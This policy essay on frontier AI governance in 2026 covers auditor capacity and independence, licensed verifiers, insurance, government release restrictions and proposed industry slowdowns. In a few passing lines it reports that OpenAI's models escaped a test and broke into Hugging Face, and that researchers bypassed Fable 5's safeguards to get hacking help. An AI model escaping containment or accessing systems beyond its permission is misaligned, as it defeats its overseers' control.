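In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

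### When six companies set the standard

The signatories will meet regularly to write safety standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning them into law. Smaller developers are not in that group, and neither are some very large companies. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that small laboratories were already unhappy in August about the government discussing its rules privately with the major companies.

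The six companies' standards could affect other developers even if Congress never acts. In a negligence lawsuit, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that courts tend to judge this by comparing the company with the best practice in its industry. If all six have an outside auditor and an independent board committee, a start-up with neither may look careless.

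Such a standard can be both too weak and too expensive. Companies face less liability when the industry's standard is low, so the six have a reason not to set it very high. But even an undemanding standard can have fixed costs. A listed company already has independent directors who can form a committee, while a start-up whose board consists of two founders and an investor would have to recruit some.

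The accord also leaves the third layer almost undefined. It names no common auditor and no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not specify who is qualified to audit a developer or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from formal requirements, but the gap is plain from the accord itself. She also warns against audits so expensive that smaller firms cannot take part.

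For now, the accord's vagueness helps small developers, who can comply by hiring a modest auditor. That will change if the signatories base more detailed standards on their own audits. They could avoid this by publishing draft standards for comment and writing a lighter version for small companies.

### Who could do the testing?

Government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms all test frontier models, but there are few of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that the specialist organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. Figures from that paper and from a CNBC report, republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, give a rough picture of who they are:

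| Organisation | Type | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year |
| CAISI (United States) | Government | Substantially less than the British institute |
| METR | Non-profit | Fewer than 50 full-time staff; about $71 million in pledges over six months of 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Mainly studies deception by models | About 15 to 20 staff |
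| Vals AI | Company | About 30 staff; raised $40 million in August 2026 |
| Accenture | Company | A large consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, is placing staff inside Anthropic |

Audit prices are mostly secret because auditors' contracts with developers are confidential. The Future Society's 2023 forecast of about €92,000 for a month-long evaluation is still one of the few public figures. Placing auditors inside a company all year would cost far more. If a law required every frontier developer to host six auditors at $500,000 each a year, the $3 million bill would equal 2.1% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing and less than 0.01% of Anthropic's spending on computing.

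Small developers may also struggle to find an auditor at any price. METR has six people inside Anthropic. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If METR placed six people in every company it audited, it would have enough staff for only eight companies.

Specialisation makes the shortage worse. SecureBio studies biological risks, for example, while Apollo Research concentrates on deception. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

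The longer each audit lasts, the fewer developers a limited number of auditors can cover. For example, 300 specialists could form 50 teams of six. If each developer needed four teams to examine different kinds of risk, the specialists could cover 12 developers a year with year-long audits, or 50 with three-month audits. If there were more than 12 developers, a law requiring permanent auditors at all of them would therefore leave some without any.

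Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The lowest, which matches the best current practice, would apply to all developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. The second, with more access to confidential information, would apply to the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out audits and so have an interest in more auditing, but they concede that some small start-ups could not manage even the lowest level and might abandon their products.

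Auditors currently choose their work partly by how dangerous a model may be and how much they can learn from it, so small developers wait longest. That is sensible while audits are voluntary, but if they were compulsory, the delay would hurt those developers. The EU's code of practice partly solves this by requiring outside evaluation only when a company can find a qualified evaluator. A careless company could abuse that exception by not looking very hard, so a regulator would need to confirm that no auditor was available.

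### Is METR independent of the companies it checks?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who question METR's independence, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR does have ties to the industry. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and other staff have worked at Anthropic. The leading developers give METR access to their models and large amounts of free use for testing. Some of METR's donors are connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying the risks of AI.

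METR accepts no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. It also took no payment when two of its staff and a contractor investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face.

Kevin Bass, a Substack author, made a more elaborate accusation. He argues that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports this argument but did not check it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. If Bass is right about the money, METR's donors would have more to give when Anthropic does well. That would be a conflict of interest, but a much weaker one than if Anthropic paid METR a fee that it could withdraw after a bad report.

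The companies' control over access is a greater concern. Auditors need to stay on good terms with a developer to see its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this can pressure them to soften their findings. The contract may also give the developer a say over the text of the report. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had assessed the risks of its open-weight model, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR did so and reported that its conclusions had not changed.

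Anthropic has since loosened its terms for some auditors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of auditors. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Auditors in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, the only auditor in the top tier, also has the same access as an employee, except to customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may publicly say whether it thinks the removals were justified.

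Employee-like access could make auditors too close to the companies they audit. Chiodo says auditors need to talk to people more than they need documents, but that those who share an office and go to staff drinks find it harder to criticise their hosts. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Anthropic cites the model of examiners who work inside large banks, but banking regulators face the same problem. Rotating the auditors every year or two would limit it.

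Auditors also depend on staff who feel free to speak. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Readers cannot tell from METR's published judgements whether it is independent. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. Either an auditor under pressure or an honest one who found little risk might have written that. It would be more useful to give accredited auditors a legal right of access, so that no developer could punish a critical report by shutting them out.

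Auditors who spend most of their time inside the leading companies may come to treat those companies' methods as the norm. A start-up that controls the same risk in a cheaper or simpler way could then struggle to pass an audit, even if the auditor takes no money from anyone in the industry.

### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could require audits without carrying them out or letting developers hire anyone they like. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It has four steps:

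1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that result.
3. Each developer must buy supervision from a licensed organisation, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government checks the licensed organisations and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

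Competition between verifiers could help small developers. One verifier might specialise in start-ups, automate most of its tests and charge little. But developers can also choose the most lenient verifier, so this approach works only if strict verifiers can stay in business.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model in which companies and private regulators copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly. Companies learn how careful each regulator is, and those under a careful one behave safely, so that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing.

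Suppose, for illustration, that careful testing costs a regulator $200,000 per developer and the government pays it $1 million for each unsafe developer it catches. A careful regulator's clients all behave well, so it loses $200,000 on each one. A careless regulator's clients misbehave, but it never notices, so it breaks even and does better than the careful one.

The model's solution is to pay regulators every time, unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With the same numbers, the careful regulator earns $800,000 per developer and the careless one loses its payment. This works only if the government discovers what the careless regulator missed. Disasters are rare, so a bad regulator might collect its fee for years. The government would have to retest a sample of approved AI models itself, which takes the same scarce experts.

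The policy analyst Dean Ball suggested a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers regularly. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm from customers' misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. If a private organisation overlooked violations, the government could withdraw its licence.

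This legal protection would be worth most to the largest companies. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of being ordered to pay $5 billion. Protection is worth about $50 million a year to a company that could pay the whole sum, but only about $100,000 to a start-up with $10 million in assets, because the start-up can't lose more than it has. If certification costs $500,000, the large company will buy it and the start-up will not. The start-up is no worse off in court, but customers and investors may prefer its certified rival. The public also gives up some of its power to sue the companies that can afford to pay.

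California's SB 813 offers a much smaller reward, because a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to accept it. That limits the advantage for large companies, but it also gives everyone less reason to be audited. State officials must publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq. Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks, and accredited verifiers must report each year on their methods and any funding that could affect their independence.

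AB 1405, the companion law on auditors, forbids them to evaluate their own earlier work or to assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. These precautions are reasonable, but they reduce the number of people available who know enough to do the audits.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create a similar system nationwide. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verifiers, helped draft the bill. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on the large laboratories for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their models. OpenAI supports the bill's provision on verifiers. A single federal licence would save small developers from paying for a separate audit in each state, if states accepted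 it.

### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover those that ignore its advice. But insurance also encourages carelessness, since someone else pays for the damage, so it reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. A study by Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, examines when this happens.

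Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on the inspections. But no insurer would cover nuclear plants in the industry's early days, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the September 2001 attacks. The government had to intervene in both cases. Trout finds that insurers price a new risk fairly well once they know it exists, but badly when it surprises them.

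An insurance requirement's effect on competition would depend on its design. Trout warns against a law that makes many AI companies buy a modest amount of cover, perhaps $100 million, for all kinds of harm and lets them use any insurer. Companies such as Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their owner, while smaller companies would have to buy cover from outside insurers. Technology firms typically pay 0.3% to 3% of the amount insured for professional liability cover, but premiums for risks as new as these could exceed 10%. For $100 million of cover, a company of MiniMax's size would pay $3 million a year at 3%, or $10 million at 10%, which is 7% of its spending on research computing.

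Trout prefers a narrow requirement that applies to a few major developers, covers only catastrophes and bans captives of this kind. A single specialised insurer would cover all of these developers, ideally a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Mutuals have a good safety record because the owners suffer from each other's accidents and watch each other closely. An insurer can also invest in safety research more readily when it has no competitors to benefit from the results.

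This design spares small developers until they reach the frontier, but then they would have to buy insurance from a mutual insurer that their competitors own. The owners could overcharge a newcomer or demand to see its methods before agreeing to cover it. A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring the insurer to accept every developer, publish its formula for premiums and keep inspection reports from its owners. Without those conditions, the insurer could become a stronger barrier than any frontier law now in force.

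### What happened with accountants and credit-rating agencies

Accountants and credit-rating agencies have long assessed companies for investors, much as AI auditors would assess developers for the public, and a few firms dominate each industry. In 1975 the SEC began to use credit ratings in its rules for brokerages, and counted only those from agencies it recognised. The first three were Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The SEC recognised a few others over the next 25 years, but by 2000 mergers had left only three. Congress made it easier for new agencies to register in 2006, yet the same three still issue the great majority of ratings.

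Official recognition was not the only cause, since investors also prefer ratings they already know. But an agency without it was at a serious disadvantage, because its ratings did not count under the rules. SB 813 could have a similar effect if California accredits two or three verifiers first and takes years to consider the next. A fixed deadline for decisions would help. Separate accreditation for each kind of risk would also help, because a small biology specialist could then qualify without being able to test for everything.

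AB 1405 may already favour accountants. Licensed accounting firms in good standing automatically satisfy some of its requirements on independence and reporting, while a specialist such as METR would have to show that it meets them. This avoids duplicating rules that accountants already follow. But the firms best placed to use the provision are probably large ones, whose prices suit large clients.

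Accounting became concentrated mainly through mergers and the demands of auditing global companies. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 reduced the five largest firms to four. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that hid its debts, and earned about as much from advising Enron as from checking its accounts. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most kinds of advice to the companies they audit and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

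Auditors are harder to discipline when there are few of them. If a regulator closed one of the Big Four accounting firms, many large companies would struggle to find another auditor without a conflict of interest. AI auditing is starting from a similar position because few organisations can do the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an oversight body modelled on the accounting board, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. That power will be credible only if other auditors can take over the work.

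Concentration among auditors can also limit shopping for lenient verdicts, which undermined credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Adding auditors will therefore lower prices and shorten waits for small developers, but it won't make audits stricter unless someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

### Who should pay?

The strongest evidence on this question comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution. Because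 the experiment changed several things at once, it does not prove that payment alone made the difference.

The main options for AI involve different risks:

| Who pays | Effect on independence | Cost to a small developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Weak if the developer also chooses the auditor | A fixed fee, so the heaviest burden | Auditors may avoid upsetting their clients |
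| An industry levy | Stronger if a separate body chooses the auditor | Small if based on spending on computing | Large companies can lobby to reduce it |
| An insurer | Stronger, because accidents cost the insurer money | A premium, which may be high for a new company | Large companies may insure themselves |
| The public | Independent of developers, but not of politicians | None | Budgets can fall and government pay is low |
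| Donors | Depends on the donors' own investments | None, if an auditor agrees to come | No developer has a right to an audit |

Anthropic's arrangements use more than one funding method. It pays Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, while METR uses its own funds. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources." Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular method because there is so little evidence, but they think even a small levy could pay for many more auditors.

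A levy on computing, as Thomas proposed for an AI self-regulator, seems the best option for small developers. If 20 of them each needed a $500,000 audit every year, the total would be $10 million. A levy of 0.005% would cover that if customers spent $200 billion a year on the computing it applied to. A higher levy could also pay for audits of the leading developers, so that no auditor's income depended on the company it was checking.

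But money would not solve the shortage of staff. The body that ran the fund would have to assign the auditors as well as pay them, and reserve some of their time for small developers. Otherwise the leading companies could hire the best specialists for other work and leave the fund with nobody to send. Public institutes could fill part of the gap. The British institute's £66 million a year would pay for about 130 audits at £500,000 each, though the institute also does research and has its own priorities. An American institute with the same budget would cost less than 0.2% of what Anthropic alone spends on computing.

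## Would release approvals or an agreed slowdown lock in today's leaders?

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but keeping it off the market requires legal power. The US government used such a power against Anthropic in June 2026, and that autumn the heads of the leading companies asked for rules that would slow them all down. Either kind of delay could change which companies lead, because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

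### What happened in June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to build a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. It came after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first let only a few dozen organisations test it, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*.

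Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards and got the model to do hacking tasks. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

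Anthropic argued that other models on the market could already do the same tasks, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

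OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released it to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch about 12 days later.

### Licensing without a licensing law

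*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, calls the result of the administration's steps in June a de facto licensing system, an argument Conner makes more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence, but officials ended up deciding what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. After the Anthropic order, any company that declined a "voluntary" request had to expect the same treatment. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and refused to publish it.

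Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. As soon as Trump signed the order, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but calls this version arbitrary.

The executive order could not have created a compulsory licence without an existing or new statute, according to the legal publication Just Security. The Commerce Department instead relied on export law, claiming that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes that claim as novel. A court might reject it, but a developer with an ageing model has good reason to negotiate rather than go to court.

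### Do companies with political access do better?

The two cases give some reason to suspect it. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over its attempt to limit military uses of its models, and in March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon contract. Anthropic lost a product already on sale, while OpenAI only had to release one more slowly. Transformer suspects that the shutdown had more to do with the feud than with the model.

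But there was a safety reason to treat the companies differently, because someone had already found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An anonymous White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Two cases are too few to tell whether politics or the fault in the model mattered more.

Large companies had better access to the people deciding. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration about Fable 5 the day before the order. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so its motive is unclear. Later in June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had lunch with Trump at the G7 summit. Fable 5 was not restored straight away, but a start-up in the same position would probably not have had such a meeting.

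Keeping these negotiations private favors today's leaders more than any one conversation with officials does. The Atlantic Council notes that the Commerce Department often explains its export restrictions in the Federal Register but negotiated Anthropic's terms in private and left no guidance for the next company. Anthropic and OpenAI now know what officials ask for, while a newcomer would have to learn it by hiring people who know or by making the same mistakes.

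The Center for American Progress also warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but no public rule would expose it if it did. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Those safeguards would help small companies most, because small companies have the least chance of settling matters informally.

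In the short run, the restrictions hurt the American leaders. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes how Chinese developers kept releasing models. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and in July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. The restrictions did not cause those releases, but they gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that Washington could not switch off.

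### What a delay costs a newcomer

Requiring approval before release could deter a newcomer with a thin margin, like the firm that spent €0.8 million on compliance and €60 million on a model worth €62 million. If each month of waiting costs €0.5 million, that firm's €1.2 million margin would fall to €0.7 million after a 30-day review and €0.2 million after a 60-day review. A 90-day review would cause a loss of €0.3 million.

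Those figures leave out any loss in the model's value during the review. If the model lost 1% of its value a month, a 60-day review would cost a further €1.2 million and the firm would stay out of the market. An established company can keep selling its current model while it waits for approval of the next one, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

When the regulator decides can matter even more. With a 90% chance of approval, the firm stays out if the regulator decides after training, because a refusal wastes the €60 million. If the regulator decides before training, a refused firm keeps that money. The firm's expected gain is then 0.9 × (62 − 60) = €1.8 million, less €0.8 million for compliance, so entering is profitable.

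A power to block training could be easier on newcomers than a power to block releases, because a refusal would come before they had paid for the training run. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so even after approving the training it would probably want to check the finished model, and the newcomer would still risk losing everything it had spent.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

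Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block AI models shortly before the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company of MiniMax's size would be exempt unless its AI revenue passed $500 million.

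Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that companies increasingly use AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan. First, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a global agreement. Amodei thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

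On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he published a second essay with five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
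- A powerful new model could not help to build a stronger successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government's authority would cover training runs as well as releases. A qualified agency could lengthen the 60- to 90-day wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would not by itself stop a company from selling the new model, so it would hurt a newcomer less than a release review of the same length.

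Two of Amodei's positions are unusual for a company seeking protection from competitors. According to quotations in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would not let companies use compliance as a defence against lawsuits. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) had criticised the September essay for ignoring liability, which grows with a company's products, while favouring audits, which cost every company about the same. The second essay partly answers that criticism but does not reduce the cost of audits.

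Anthropic has adopted milder versions of its own proposals. It postponed the first stage of its next model's training from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to improve future ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Outside evaluators could partly solve this if they were free to publish the dates.

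### Is it a cartel or a bid for capture?

On 13 September, the Trump adviser David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they need nobody's permission to slow down. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, and said that if they insisted on their preferred regulations, it would show they were seeking regulatory capture.

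The cartel argument has a sound economic basis. Suppose each leading company spends $6 billion on every new model and releases one every six months, which works out to $1 billion a month. If they all agree to release one every eight months instead, each spends $750 million a month. Customers get slower improvement but have no better supplier to turn to, so the leaders save money without losing sales. The same companies can also honestly believe that going slower is safer.

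But if developers a few months behind keep going at full speed, the leaders soon lose customers to them. A slowdown among the leaders is therefore most profitable for them when another rule also holds back the followers. Sacks raised a related concern when he objected to evaluators policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

His advice to slow down individually also has a weakness, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rival. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but the risk of losing a lead explains why a company might slow down only if its rivals did too.

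After the second essay appeared, Sacks wrote that Amodei's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. That would be a strong objection to rules covering every developer, but it is much weaker against Anthropic's June thresholds, which would exempt nearly all of those models. A better objection is that a future agency could lower the thresholds.

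Sacks had also compared approval to waiting at the DMV, the American vehicle licensing office, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes. Long queues are a real danger while so few people can test frontier models. If reviewers handled one model a month and the leaders submitted 15 a year, the backlog would grow by three models a year before any newcomer applied. An agency could protect newcomers from the backlog by reserving some reviews for them, or by letting a model proceed if nobody reviewed it in time, though the second option would be riskier for the public.

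So far, only an attempt at capture is visible. VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had passed no new laws 11 weeks after the September essay. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires that policy move away from the public interest, and policy has not moved.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law treats competitors' agreements in two ways. Courts condemn some, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed for models that fail safety tests. Felstead assesses the legal risk, and the likely effect on newcomers follows from how each pause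 works:

| Kind of pause | Legal risk | Likely effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement | They can catch up with whoever pauses |
| Companies sign an agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as a restriction on output | They can catch up if they stay out, but have no say in the terms |
| Each company signs with the same auditor, whose warnings oblige all of them to pause | In between | A member may have to stop because a competitor's model failed |
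| A law requires the pause | None under antitrust law | Depends on which companies the law covers |

The September essay mostly concerned agreements between companies, the riskiest kind, and Amodei acknowledged that some of them would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court is unlikely to uphold an agreement it sees purely as a restriction on output, even if the companies' motive is safety. The law firm suggests that companies invest in safety research together but set their schedules independently.

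Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

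Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could be barriers to entry. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

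Several of these critics also say that companies can already work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the current head of the Justice Department's antitrust division and a predecessor making the same point. This is probably true of sharing information on vulnerabilities, which a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity treats as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

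Felstead would close that gap by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from being automatically ruled illegal but does not cover agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow safety pauses that companies agreed to through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Newcomers would also need a right to see and comment on the terms before the leaders adopt them. A law requiring the pause would give them that opportunity through the ordinary legislative process and would avoid the antitrust problem.

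### Who has to wait?

A wait of 60 to 90 days would not set a company back by the full 60 to 90 days, because its researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research one and a half times as fast. During a 90-day wait, the researchers do three months of work with the old model that would have taken two months with the new one, so the company loses one month. In general, the loss is

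wait × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

where s is how many times faster research goes with the new model. If only the leader has to wait, its lead shrinks by that amount:

| Speed of research with the new model | Lead lost in a 60-day wait | Lead lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 0.3 months | 0.5 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 0.7 months | 1 month |
| 2 times as fast | 1 month | 1.5 months |
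| 3 times as fast | 1.3 months | 2 months |

A leader that is three months ahead, and whose new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, would be two months ahead after a 90-day wait. If this happened with each new model, the lead would disappear after three models. The more a company relies on AI to do its research, the more of its lead it would lose.

If everyone has to wait, the follower also loses a month when it builds a model as good as the leader's, so the leader's advantage narrows for a while and then returns to three months. Rules can therefore preserve a ranking even if they treat every company identically. Townhall predicts that the gap between open and closed models will close on its own "unless Washington keeps it open", and a universal wait could have roughly the same effect as Washington keeping it open.

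Whether a mandatory wait would narrow the leader's lead depends on how the law is worded. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to a new model that advances the frontier. If Congress used that definition, a follower that only matched the leader would not have to wait, and the lead would narrow. If Congress instead applied the wait to every model above a fixed level of capability, each developer would have to wait as it reached that level. The frontier definition is better for competition, but a fixed level is better for safety if the danger comes from what a model can do, because the second company to build a dangerous model may be less careful than the first.

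The agency's power to extend the wait could upset either version. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 30-day extension for one company could give another the lead. An agency that decided case by case, as officials did in June, would have great influence over the ranking. Congress could limit that influence by tying extensions to published test results, under the same rules for every developer.

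Whether these measures would lock in today's leaders also depends on foreign developers. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, from China, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. CAISI judged one Chinese model to be about eight months behind in May and another about six months behind in July. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show a steady trend.

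If Raschka is right, a 90-day wait is as long as the gap between the leading American models and the best downloadable ones. By the time a leading American company could use its new model for research, anyone might be able to download one about as good. The wait would still give the company's staff time to study their model, but it would not keep models that capable out of AI research. If Amodei is right, the leaders could wait 90 days and still be months ahead. Their lead may be larger than Raschka's figure because they have stronger unreleased models.

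The Chinese government also has little reason to join. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies". Trump rejected the slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### What if nobody may proceed?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. No company could buy or negotiate an exemption, so officials would not be choosing which company goes first.

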